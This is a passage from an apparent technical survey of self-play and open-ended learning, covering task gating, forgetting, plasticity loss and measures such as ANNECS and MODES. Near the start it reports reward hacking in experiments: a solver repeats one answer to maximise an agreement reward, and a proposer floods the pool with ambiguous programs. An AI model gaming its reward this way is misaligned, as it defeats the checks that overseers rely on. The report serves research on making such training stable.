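| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | checked | checked | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| on | checked | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| on | unchecked | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
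| off | checked | checked | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| off | unchecked | checked | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| off | checked | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| off | unchecked | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Before training* | | | *0.14* | *0.53* |

In Python, the solver improved from 0.14 to about 0.7 with the gate, even when neither reward used the interpreter. Without the gate, the solver ended up worse than before training, whichever rewards were used.

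The runs without a gate failed in two ways. With an agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same answer 16 times in a row, which earns the highest possible reward even if the answer is wrong. Within about 200 training steps, the reward was near its maximum and accuracy was near zero. The bad tasks also earned higher rewards than the good ones, because agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs.

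With a checked reward, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output depended on details like the order in which Python stored a set or how it displayed a decimal. These programs have no fixed answer, so the solver learned nothing useful from being checked against the interpreter's output.

Pu and colleagues also found that with an agreement reward and no gate, the collapse came sooner if the proposer's reward was checked. They call this the grounded proposer paradox, and attribute it to such a proposer writing clean, well-structured programs, which are the easiest for the solver to agree on. Both runs ended near zero, so they differed only in how quickly they collapsed.

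### The same experiment in a small language

Python might be a special case, because the model had already seen a lot of it and a Python program's output can vary from run to run. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in an artificial language with 15 operations, such as adding, taking the larger of two numbers or choosing between two values. Every program in this language takes two whole numbers and returns one, which is always the same for the same input.

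Without a gate, the runs with an agreement reward still collapsed, from 0.53 to 0.38 and 0.18. Neither variable output nor earlier practice with Python can explain this collapse. The runs with a checked reward ended at 0.50 and 0.58, close to where they started. Every working program in this language has exactly one right answer, which partly replaces the gate.

The table gives weaker evidence that the gate helps the solver learn in this language. Each figure comes from 150 test questions and could easily be off by four points by chance, so the 0.58 without a gate is indistinguishable from the 0.60 with one. The drops under an agreement reward are far outside that range, but the gains with the gate on are only 7 to 10 points.

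### A gate that lets some bad programs in

Real filters are rarely perfect, so Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of the failing Python programs through. Neither reward used the interpreter in these runs. Accuracy was 0.674 with a perfect filter, 0.668 when the filter admitted 5% of failing programs, 0.651 at 20%, and 0.004 at 40%.

The damage shows up in the training data before it shows up on the test. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while the test score had hardly moved. A builder with some checked answers can monitor this gap. The choice of test also matters, because a broader test that included other kinds of questions hid the collapse on the task the solver was practising. The score on that test was 0.329 at 40%, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

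These limits are tighter than earlier work suggests. According to Pu and colleagues, theory for a fixed set of tasks predicts that a model can learn from an unreliable checker as long as the checker accepts good items more often than bad ones. Their gate admitted every good program and, at 40%, still rejected most bad ones, but training collapsed anyway. They argue that in self-play, bad tasks also influence what the proposer writes next, so errors compound, as they did in NELL.

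In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of failing programs, to test whether a more mature solver could cope. By step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run with a strict gate throughout, even though a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm. A late leak may do more harm than an early one, though the experiment doesn't show why. Results may also vary a lot between runs, in which case the exact point of collapse, somewhere between 20% and 40%, is uncertain too.

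### The ceiling in stable runs

A strict gate prevented the solver from collapsing, but the solver still stopped improving. In the run with both rewards checked, progress was fast for about 160 steps, while the proposer supplied new problems. Progress then slowed as the solver practised on stored problems, and stopped at about step 440. In the late stages of the run with neither reward checked, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool.

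Loosening the gate to admit up to 20% of failing programs did not change the flow of usable tasks, and the strict gate gave the best scores on both tests. Pu and colleagues conclude that usable tasks are scarce because only a narrow range of difficulty suits the solver and the proposer has limited ability to invent new problems. They recommend occasionally adding problems from outside or ordering tasks better.

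### Which checks exist for which tasks

A gate needs something that can tell a good task from a bad one, and the available checks differ a great deal between subjects.

| Kind of task | Check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing an obstacle course | physics simulator | whether the walker would manage outside the simulation |
| Predicting a program's output | interpreter, run twice | programs whose output only rarely varies |
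| Proving a theorem | the proof checker Lean | whether the theorem is new or worth proving |
| Optimisation, such as planning production | optimisation software | whether the problem resembles one that people face |
| Questions about a document | an answer taken from the document | whether the document is right |
| Mathematics problems in plain English | the solver's majority vote | errors that the solver makes consistently |
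| Facts from the web | agreement between extractors, and human corrections | errors that extractors share, and false web pages |
| Essays, dialogue, research ideas | a model as judge, perhaps with written criteria | whether the judge rewards quality or only its appearance |

Self-play research is concentrated at the top of this list. Yu and colleagues surveyed the field and found far more studies of tasks with checkable answers than of tasks without. They also tested how well models can judge responses without a check. They asked nine models to pick the better response in 150 cases where the worse one might win because it was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Without guidance, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, where guessing would score 0.5. With a rubric, a written list of criteria for the task, they ranged from 0.64 to 0.84.

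The rubric makes a large difference, but the best judge still chose wrongly in about one case in six. The cases were chosen to mislead, so judges would probably do better on ordinary responses. But training rewards a solver for whatever the judge prefers, which pushes it towards such misleading responses. Someone also has to write the rubric, which brings back some of the human work that self-play was supposed to remove.

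Another approach is to have several groups of models evaluate each other instead of letting one model grade itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists this among the responses to instability. The arithmetic of agreement suggests it would help only if the groups make different mistakes, and groups that all descend from one model may not.

### Better rewards or better filters?

Pu and colleagues argue from their result that what enters the training pool matters more than how the system scores it afterwards. They contrast this with much current work, which tries to stabilise self-play by correcting the reward, for example by penalising confident wrong answers. In their runs the agreement reward gave bad data a lot of weight, contrary to the objection they expected, that a good reward would give it little.

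The results depended more on the gate than on the link between reward and truth, although *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites the experiment as showing that collapse is the default if either fails. With the gate on, the solver reached 0.67 on agreement rewards alone, only four points below the run in which the interpreter checked everything. The gate itself used the interpreter, so even this run had an outside check at one point in the loop. Agreement can lead a solver to the truth only if its most common answer to a well-posed question is usually right, much as the formula for accuracy requires classifiers that beat chance.

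Evidence that rewards matter comes from systems that already have a strict check. *CompassPlay* changes only the proposer's reward, while Python or Lean verifies every answer, and it gains a few points over the usual difficulty reward. Jiang and colleagues build the check into the reward itself by multiplying three factors:

proposer's reward = validity × correctness × structure.

Validity multiplies the rest of the reward and is 0 unless the optimisation software can read the problem and find a best solution, so an invalid problem earns nothing. Correctness is lower if the proposer's own code fails to reproduce that solution, and structure measures how much the problem is likely to teach. When the researchers replaced this reward with a simple pass or fail, the solver did worse. A zero reward discourages the proposer from writing invalid problems, but it doesn't by itself keep them out of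 the solver's training.

These findings are compatible, because the filter determines whether the loop stays stable, while the reward affects how much the solver gains from a stable loop. A builder with an interpreter or a proof checker should therefore use it to filter tasks first and refine the rewards later. How far this applies is less certain, because Pu and colleagues used one small model and two kinds of program. R-Zero, which has no outside check, declined slowly over several rounds and never approached zero in the published runs. Builders working with essays or research ideas mostly don't face this choice yet, since both the filter and the reward would have to rely on a model's judgement.

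## Keeping old skills while adding new ones

A solver that passes a reliable check on a task today may fail it after a thousand more rounds of training on other tasks. If a learner solves ten new tasks a day and forgets ten old ones, its log of newly solved tasks keeps growing while its solved set stays the same size. Builders have tried four ways to prevent forgetting: re-checking old tasks before accepting any change, giving each task its own solver, training one network on everything, and storing skills as programs.

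### PowerPlay

The strictest arrangement refuses any new skill that costs an old one. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a program that searches for two things at once, a new task and a change to the solver. It accepts a pair only if

1. the old solver fails the new task,
2. the changed solver solves it, and
3. the changed solver still solves every earlier task.

The changed solver then replaces the old one, and the search starts again. Each task comes with a procedure that decides whether the solver has succeeded. A task can also be to solve an earlier one faster or with less storage. NELL's first version kept its gains more crudely, by never withdrawing a belief, so it preserved false beliefs as well as true ones.

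Short computer programs generate the pairs. Each program must write a task, change the solver and show that the three conditions hold before its time runs out. With the simplest weighting, a program of L bits gets 2ᵐ⁻ᴸ steps in round m, and m increases by one after each unsuccessful round. In round 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 7-bit program gets 8. The search stops at the first pair that passes, so the next task is roughly the one quickest to describe, solve and re-check.

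In a toy example, the solver answers yes or no to whole numbers from 1 to 9. It answers yes to any number above a threshold *a*, which starts at 5. A task is one number with a required answer. The search tries changing *a* before adding a rule, because a new rule takes longer to describe.

| Step | Candidate task | Change to the solver | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 → no | raise a to 7 | accepted, no earlier tasks to check |
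| 2 | 6 → yes | lower a to 5 | rejected, 7 would get a yes again |
| 2 | 9 → no | raise a to 9 | accepted, 7 still gets a no |
| 3 | 3 → yes | lower a to 2 | rejected, 7 and 9 would get a yes |
| 3 | 3 → yes | add a rule: yes to any number below 4 | accepted, 7 and 9 still get a no |

After step 2 the solver outputs no for every input, and any value of a that produces a new yes also produces a yes for 9. The solver therefore has to become more complex. After step 3 it also outputs yes for 1 and 2, which it never practised, so "2 → yes" can no longer count as a new task.

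### The cost of re-checking

If PowerPlay re-tests every earlier task whenever it adds a new one, reaching 1,000 tasks takes at least 499,500 re-tests, not counting those for rejected candidates. Schmidhuber suggests several ways to reduce this number. The program can record which parts of the solver each task uses, then re-test only the tasks that use a changed part. It can also freeze all existing parts and only add new ones, so that old solutions can't break. In principle, a mathematical proof about the solver could replace re-testing.

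Re-testing also needs conditions that the program can reproduce. A simulator can restart from the same state, but the outside world can't. PowerPlay therefore re-tests real-world tasks by replaying the recorded inputs and checking that the solver still responds with the same actions.

Schmidhuber also describes looser versions. One allows the solver to lose some abilities if the combined time and storage needed to solve all tasks so far falls by a set minimum. Another accepts a change if the probability of forgetting anything is below a threshold.

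### The first experiments

*First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) began with a small network that labels points in a square as 0 or 1. Search time was split equally between simplifying the network and finding points it mislabelled. At first a straight line separated the two labels, but the boundary had to bend as tasks accumulated, much as the toy solver needed a second rule.

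In the second experiment, a network with 1,120 connections moved a small window over a photograph of Lugano. It learned 340 tasks of its own making in eight hours on an ordinary PC. Of these, 67 were new skills and 273 simplified the network. A typical task used about 600 connections. The search could change up to 15 connections to learn a new skill, but it changed only 2.9 on average. Changing fewer connections disturbs fewer old tasks, so small changes are quicker to re-check and the search tends to select them.

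These numbers show that the bookkeeping works, but not that the skills were worth having. Each new task was a random input code on which the old network failed to halt in time. The changed network had to halt on that code, and its internal state when it halted became the answer it had to reproduce later. Srivastava and colleagues set no outside tasks, and left to future work whether such play helps with them.

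### Would it only invent trivial tasks?

The three conditions don't require a task to be useful. Schmidhuber himself points out that PowerPlay might keep inventing trivial tasks forever, using a separate, unused part of the solver for each so that it never interferes with the rest.

Schmidhuber replies that the solver eventually runs out of unused parts and has to find solutions that serve several tasks. He also expects reuse to begin well before that, because a task that existing code nearly solves is often the quickest to find. The photograph experiment gives this second reply some support, since most of the connections behind each new skill were already in use. But a solver can reuse its parts and still learn nothing of value. Schmidhuber concedes that the search is greedy, and that many easy tasks may delay hard ones, at least for a while. He suggests regularly inserting tasks from outside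 to steer the search, but then a person is again deciding what is worth learning.

### A separate solver for each task

POET doesn't need to re-check old courses because each course has its own walker, which training on other courses can't damage. The set of solved tasks therefore belongs to the whole collection of walkers, not any single one. Enhanced POET also archives the courses it retires, along with their walkers.

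Storing such small networks takes almost no space, but there may be none that suits a new course. Transfer spreads skills between courses but doesn't merge them. Wang and colleagues suggest merging them by scoring one walker on several courses together, as a single compound course, but they did not build this version.

### One network for all tasks

Training a single network on every task, as ACCEL does, can damage old skills because each update changes weights they depend on. The resulting loss of performance on tasks that no longer appear in training is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual defence is to keep mixing in old tasks, which leaves less training time for new ones.

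A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training networks on a sequence of equally hard image tasks. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, and 1,000 kinds gave about half a million possible pairs. The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as badly as a network with no hidden layers.

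Another of their experiments is closer to open-ended learning. A simulated four-legged robot was trained with PPO to walk on ground that never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. The task stayed the same, but a reinforcement learner's training data changes whenever its behaviour does.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at every training step. Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of image tasks, as did networks trained with a penalty on large weights. Resetting a unit could in principle erase part of an old skill. The experiments don't show whether it does, because they tested the ability to learn and not memory for tasks that had dropped out of training.

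Whether this affects language models has become clearer since. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. In the larger models, practice on other languages helped at first, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese less well. Larger models lasted longer, according to the fitted rule

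T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters the rule gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation, since the largest model tested was a third of that size.

Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed throughout, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small, and it is much milder than the robot's collapse. None of the internal symptoms they measured, such as inactive units and growing weights, fully explained it. A larger model may be enough for a learner with a fixed training budget, but it only postpones the problem for one meant to run indefinitely.

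### Skills stored as programs

A fourth arrangement stores skills as code outside the network. Adding a program to a library leaves the other programs unchanged, so the agent keeps its old skills unless it deletes or overwrites them. The best-known early example is Voyager (2023), a Minecraft agent. A language model proposed goals, wrote code to reach them and stored the working code as skills that later programs could call.

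Current agents commonly keep notes, programs or both between sessions through a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools and memory. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested whether such memory helps over a long run. Its tasks come from ARC, a collection of puzzles where a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. People supply the tasks, so the paper tests keeping skills, not inventing them.

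The main run has 200 puzzles drawn from 25 rules, with four rules active at a time. A rule appears in bursts of about three puzzles, goes away for about thirty, and then returns with a new grid, so the learner can't reuse a remembered answer. New rules appear until puzzle 97. For each puzzle, the learner can ask for up to eight demonstrations and make up to eight wrong attempts, with a one-point penalty for each. The penalty for a failed puzzle is the full 16 points.

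Afterwards the researchers freeze the learner and give it two tests. One has 100 new puzzles from the 25 familiar rules, and the other has 100 rules that it has never seen. The score is the share of points saved:

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀.

U is the learner's average cost per puzzle, and U₀ is its average cost when its memory is wiped before every puzzle. If wiping the memory raises the average cost from 4 points to 8, S is 0.5.

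| What the learner keeps | Qwen3.5-9B, familiar rules | Qwen3.5-9B, unseen rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, familiar rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations it has paid for | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| One checked program per rule, stored automatically | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Whatever it chooses to store in the harness | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Programs in the harness, with expert instructions | 0.03 | about 0 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
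| Changes to its own weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | not tested | not tested |

A skill stored in a library can still go unused if the learner doesn't retrieve it. Left to itself, neither model's harness beat a simple cache of old demonstrations. GLM had written down a rule for every task, but its harness showed it only six notes per puzzle, chosen before the puzzle was known. GLM received the right note on 40 of the 154 occasions when a task returned. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, showed no measurable savings in three harnesses with their standard prompts. Asking it after every puzzle to store anything useful made a measurable difference in only one of the three, where its savings on familiar rules were 0.42. With instructions to write, check and reuse a program for each rule, its savings were between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three.

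For the last row of the table, Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen after each round, adjusting its weights to imitate GLM's responses in situations that Qwen had met. On familiar rules this did about as well as stored programs, given the margins of error. On unseen rules it was the only method with a measurable gain. Untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles inside the harness and 31 without it, so part of the gain came from using the harness better. The trained version solved 47 to 52, so it had also got better at the puzzles themselves.

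The comparison favours weights in one respect, because the weight-based method needs a stronger model as a teacher. Qwen was also tested with GLM's notes and expert instructions for both models, which saved 0.34 on familiar rules but made no measurable saving on unseen ones. The models were fairly small and the puzzles came from the easiest of three ARC editions, so stronger models may make better use of a library.

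### Stored behaviours and reusable parts

In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) offer a possible explanation for why a library of correct programs helped so little with new rules. They argue that POET, Voyager and similar systems store whole behaviours, which an agent can replay when a similar situation comes up. For unfamiliar tasks, they think a learner needs a small set of basic operations, such as comparing or retrieving, and rules for combining them. An agent that has learned the sequence "search, interact, verify" on land could keep the sequence underwater and replace only "move to" with "swim to".

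They add that the learner should look for the smallest set of parts that can rebuild all its successful solutions, because otherwise its library fills up with fragments that each fit only one task. Eurisko's history gives this idea some support, since useful new heuristics began to appear only after Lenat had broken the old ones into small parts.

Their description is a little unfair to POET, where a copied walker goes on training and can turn an old gait into a new one. Momennejad and Raileanu acknowledge a rival view, that recombination emerges from enough training without being built in, but reply that scale alone doesn't make a system transparent or quick to learn from little data. The Continual-ARC results partly support each side. Whole stored programs did not carry over to new rules, as Momennejad and Raileanu would expect, but ordinary weight training did, after only 200 puzzles and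 with no explicit parts.

They propose several measurements but do not run them. One counts how often the same part appears in solutions to unrelated kinds of task. Another tests the learner on longer combinations than it met in training. A third keeps the parts fixed and changes the environment. A researcher could also remove one part and check whether the learner then fails on exactly the tasks that need it.

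The ARC puzzles would suit such a test. The generators behind Continual-ARC build all 400 rules in ARC's original training set from 160 basic functions. Lenton and colleagues infer from this that the familiar and unseen rules share building blocks, but their unseen rules come from a different set, so the overlap is uncertain. The 375 training rules that the main run doesn't use would give a cleaner comparison. A researcher could separate those that need only functions the learner has already met from those that need a new one, then compare a library of whole programs with a library of parts on each group. If Momennejad and Raileanu are right, the library of parts should do clearly better on the first group and have little or no advantage on the second. Because the rules are public, a language model may have seen them in training, so a private set built in the same way would be safer.

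## Measuring whether the set of solved tasks still grows

A learner can keep all its skills but stop gaining new ones. An ordinary benchmark score doesn't show this, because it measures progress on a set of questions that people chose beforehand. POET invents its courses as it runs, so a score on any fixed set of them stops rising once the walkers can cross them all, even if POET is still inventing harder ones.

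Counting the system's output doesn't work either, because a program can change a number in a solved task, solve the new task and repeat this forever. Errors can also raise the count, and NELL's list of card games grew fastest when nearly every new entry was false.

### ANNECS

Wang and colleagues introduced a stricter count with Enhanced POET. They call it ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

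1. When POET creates it, the course is neither too hard nor too easy for the walkers, including those from retired courses.
2. The system eventually solves it.

The reasoning is that if existing walkers can already cross every new course, the system has stopped producing new challenges. Under the second condition, impassable courses don't count.

The ledger below is invented. It uses the original POET's limits, so the best score on a course must lie between 50 and 300 when the course is created, and a walker solves a course by reaching 230.

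| Course | Best active walker at creation | Best retired walker at creation | What happens next | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | none yet | solved after 600 rounds | yes |
| 2 | 35 | 20 | rejected | no, too hard |
| 3 | 310 | 90 | rejected | no, too easy |
| 4 | 180 | 305 | admitted and solved | no, too easy for a retired walker |
| 5 | 90 | 60 | retired with a best score of 190 | no, never solved |
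| 6 | 240 | 150 | admitted, already solved | yes |
| 7 | 225 | 210 | solved after 10 rounds | yes |
| 8 | 75 | 130 | still in training, best score 160 | not yet |

Walkers can cross five of the eight courses, but ANNECS is 3. It would rise to 4 if a walker solved course 8. Course 6 counts even though a walker could cross it from the start, because its score was below the upper limit. If course 7 were course 1 with a slightly wider gap, it would count as much as course 1, although the walkers would have had almost nothing left to learn.

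### Why the curve bends

Wang and colleagues ran the original POET and Enhanced POET five times each for 60,000 iterations and compared the median counts. The counts rose together at first, but the original POET's flattened after about 20,000 iterations, which they attribute to its limited terrain format. Enhanced POET's count kept rising almost linearly, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 iterations.

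They attribute the slowdown to later courses being harder, so walkers need more training to reach the score of 200 that lets a course have offspring. They don't show the data behind this, but it is plausible, since walkers in the original POET took over three times as many rounds to solve the hardest class of courses as the easiest.

The rival explanation is that the domain is already running out of courses that a walker can physically cross, as Wang and colleagues expect it to do eventually. Since both causes would slow the count, ANNECS can't separate them, but other records from the same run could:

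- **Training time per course.** If difficulty is the cause, the time from a course's creation to a score of 200 should keep growing.
- **Reasons for rejection.** If the domain is running out, more of the new courses should be either impassable or easy for some stored walker.
- **Novelty of the best candidates.** This should shrink as the domain runs out, but not merely because courses get harder.
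- **A longer training period.** Someone could restart a late stage of the run with several times as much training between rounds of mutation. The old rate per round should return if difficulty is the cause.

The straight part of the curve can also mislead, because a system that always adds as many courses as it is allowed produces a straight line however many more it could have made. Enhanced POET tries to create courses only 400 times in a full run, and POET admits a limited number each time.

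Growth could also slow because the solver reaches a limit. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) replaced Enhanced POET's fixed walker networks with ones that evolve their own structure. With fixed networks of two 40-unit layers, ANNECS grew more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. With two 20-unit layers, it was much lower throughout. With the best version of the evolving networks, it kept growing at a steady rate. Nasir and colleagues take this as evidence that fixed networks run out of capacity.

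The gap between the two fixed networks supports this, because only their size differed. The comparison with evolving networks is less clear because the training algorithm also differed. The best version generally used fewer units than the others, so its advantage probably came from something other than size. Nasir and colleagues ran each method only twice, because one run took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor-hours.

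### What ANNECS misses

ANNECS depends on limits set by hand. Raising the upper limit in the ledger from 300 to 320 would let courses 3 and 4 count, and lowering it to 230 would remove course 6. The count also has no common unit, so 200 obstacle courses and 200 Python problems are not equal amounts of progress. ANNECS gives a fair comparison between two versions of POET on the same kind of course with the same limits, but not between POET and *Absolute Zero*.

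*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) makes the more serious criticism that ANNECS can keep rising while the agent gains no general ability. This could happen in a system that only makes mazes, if the agent struggles with each new variation before solving it. Measures based only on novelty have the same fault. The paper suggests that a general measure would have to combine the agent's behaviour with the novelty of the tasks, described in a way that works in any domain.

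Faldor and colleagues tried to exclude small variations with ANNECS-OMNI, which adds a third condition: a language model must judge the new task interesting compared with those already solved. The count rose for as long as they could afford to run OMNI-EPIC, and they call this a new high point for the field. However, OMNI-EPIC already uses a language model to discard uninteresting tasks, so the third condition largely repeats that filter. The runs were also short, and the success functions were often wrong.

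ANNECS also never falls. That suits POET, which keeps a separate walker for each course, but a single network can forget a task after the task has been counted. A builder with one network has to re-test old tasks and subtract any the network can no longer solve.

### Evolutionary activity statistics

Artificial-life researchers faced the same problem earlier, since simulated organisms have no fixed target either. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, measured whether evolution keeps producing innovations that last. Their procedure has four steps:

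1. Choose what to count, such as genotypes or families of species. They call these units components.
2. Give each component a counter that rises by one for every time step it exists.
3. Run a neutral shadow, a copy of the simulation with the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but with random choices of which individuals reproduce and die.
4. Compare the counters. The age at which a component becomes likelier in the real run than in the shadow is the threshold for treating its survival as a sign of adaptation.

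They then track three numbers. Diversity is the number of components present, mean activity is their average age, and new activity is the total age of the components near the threshold, divided by diversity. With components aged 10, 4 and 1 and a threshold of 4, diversity is 3, mean activity is 5 and new activity is 4/3.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
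| No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | Echo with a very high or very low mutation rate |
| Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| Unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Echo, a simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate, did not reach the unbounded class under any settings that Bedau and colleagues tried, but two databases of fossil families did fall into it. The fossil result is less certain than it looks because recent rocks hold more fossils, which may exaggerate the growth in diversity.

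A shadow run would be a useful control for POET. It would admit as many courses as the real run, at the same times, but choose them at random. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic might see POET as a nearly random walk through possible courses, and they respond by describing the walkers' impressive skills. Comparing POET with its shadow would test the objection quantitatively.

The classification is easy to satisfy. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built deliberately simple models to see which would pass. In one, parasites spread over a 256 by 256 grid of hosts. Each host and parasite is a 32-bit string, and a parasite can displace a neighbour if it matches the host at least as well. Diversity kept growing and new activity stayed positive, so Maley classed the model as unbounded, but noted that its new activity was still below the shadow's and had to be extrapolated.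 The run stopped with half the grid full, before space could run out. Maley called the models' success underwhelming and concluded that open-ended evolution must require more than this test measures.

Mean activity can also rise without innovation. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues point out in *The MODES Toolbox* that it will rise forever if selection merely preserves a single component. Using the median helps only until more than half of the components are preserved this way.

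Finally, *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) notes that statistics can cover only kinds of component specified beforehand, so they may miss a new kind altogether. Bedau and colleagues reply that a major innovation often shows up at other levels. For example, counts of cell types would jump when multicellular life appeared.

### The MODES toolbox

Dolson and colleagues replace the single classification with four measurements. They first apply a persistence filter, which keeps a component only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later. This removes most of the harmful mutants that appear and die out. They then measure:

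- **Change**, the number of surviving components that were absent at the previous checkpoint.
- **Novelty**, the number that have never appeared at any earlier checkpoint.
- **Complexity**, the largest number of informative sites in any one genome. A site is informative if removing it or replacing it with a blank lowers the organism's fitness.
- **Ecology**, the Shannon entropy of the population, which is higher when there are more components and their shares are more equal. Four components with equal shares give 2 bits.

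Suppose the survivors at three checkpoints are A and B, then B and C, then A and C. Change is 1 at both later checkpoints. Novelty is 1 at the second, when C first appears, but 0 at the third, because A was already present at the first. A system that cycles through old forms therefore shows change without novelty, and a log of activity alone would not show this.

The filter's length affects every result because a shorter filter lets more components through. Two systems can therefore be compared only if they use the same length. Removing one site at a time also misses combinations. If two sites back each other up, removing either one does no harm, so a robust genome looks simpler than a fragile one.

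In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues object that some of the measurements make sense only in Avida, a world of self-copying programs. That seems too strong, because Dolson and colleagues also applied them to a much simpler model with strings of 0s and 1s. But measuring complexity requires a genome with removable parts, and a language model has no obvious equivalent.

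Dolson and colleagues also recommend fitting several mathematical functions to a curve and checking whether the best fit has an upper limit, rather than judging by eye whether the curve is levelling off. This is a better test, but it still extrapolates from a finite run.

The four measurements may not rise together. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) found that novelty, complexity, and adaptation were only loosely connected, so a builder who tracks one can't assume the others are rising.

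### TerraLingua and Genesis

Two measurements from 2026 show how much the choice of measure matters. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a grid world where language-model agents gather food, reproduce, die and leave notes that others can read and edit. A separate model, which can't influence the world, scores each note's novelty from 0 to 5 against all earlier notes and traces which of them the note built on. The researchers ran eight versions five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. The table gives averages for four of them.

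| Version | Steps before the run ended | Notes scored as highly novel | Complexity of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Agents can't see existing notes | 2,251 | 0.12% | 0.60 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 0.19% | 0.73 |

The versions rank differently on different measures. The agents that couldn't see notes lasted longest and wrote very many notes, but rarely built on earlier ones. The researchers argue that novelty has to come with persistence, longer chains of descent and rising complexity, and consider the standard version the most open-ended. Its longest chains averaged 175 notes, compared with 102 in the version with plentiful food.

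Run length complicates this comparison. The standard runs lasted four times as long, so the version with plentiful food added links to its longest chains about twice as fast. Its greater share of novel notes may also be partly due to its shorter runs, since a note is more likely to be new when few others exist. Comparing all versions after the same number of steps or notes would be fairer.

*Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) simulates evolution without a fitness function, the score that usually decides which simulated organisms reproduce. Sharma ran the simulation twelve times, for 10,000 generations each. A run counted as sustained if typically at least 10% of genetic changes lasted more than 500 generations, and as open-ended only if the organisms' complexity, measured by how poorly a description of them compresses, kept rising. Seven runs were sustained, but none was open-ended. Complexity levelled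 off between 140 and 155 in all seven.

Genesis also puts archived genotypes back into the population when novelty falls, and without this mechanism over 90% of runs failed. Some of the sustained activity may therefore come from old forms returning. This could be checked with the novelty measurement in MODES.

### Outside tests and the price of each new task

All of these counts use tasks or organisms that the system made itself. A builder can also test the system on outside tasks that it never trains on, as Mitsides and colleagues did with unseen Craftax worlds. If the count of solved tasks rises while the outside score stays flat, the system may be making variations of what it already does, or it may be learning something the test doesn't cover. Because of the second possibility, several narrow tests are more useful than one broad one. If the results influence which tasks the system admits,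 the test becomes a training goal.

Another test is to run saved early, middle and late copies of the solver on tasks from each period. This shows whether early copies fail on late tasks and whether late copies can still solve early ones.

A builder should also measure how much computation each newly solved task takes. For each stretch of a run, this is the total computation, including failed candidates and transfer attempts, divided by the number of newly solved tasks. If 2 billion simulation steps yield 200 newly solved tasks early on and 50 later, the computation per task has risen from 10 million steps to 40 million. A plot of ANNECS against iterations may not show this rise. Nasir and colleagues' best version, for example, kept its steady rate partly by evaluating more walkers than any other version.

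### Logs to keep

- Each proposed task's parent, the best score of any stored solver on it, and the reason for any rejection.
- The computation spent on each admitted task until a solver succeeded or the system dropped it.
- The current solver's results on a fixed sample of old tasks, at regular intervals.
- Scores on outside tests.
- A sample of answers that people or an independent program have checked, if the system labels its own answers.

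| Why growth has slowed or stopped | Pattern in the logs |
|---|---|
| The task space is running out | Candidates are impassable, too easy or close to stored tasks, and extra training doesn't restore the rate |
| Tasks are getting harder | Candidates are still new and suitable, but each takes longer to solve, and extra training restores the rate |
| The solver has reached its capacity | Admitted tasks stay unsolved despite extra training, but a larger solver learns them |
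| The proposer is repeating itself | Most proposals are too easy and their variety falls, while an outside source still supplies suitable tasks |
| The solver is forgetting | It keeps solving new tasks while its results on old ones fall |
| The check is faulty | Reward and the number of "solved" tasks rise while accuracy on the checked sample falls |

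## Whether growth can go on without limit

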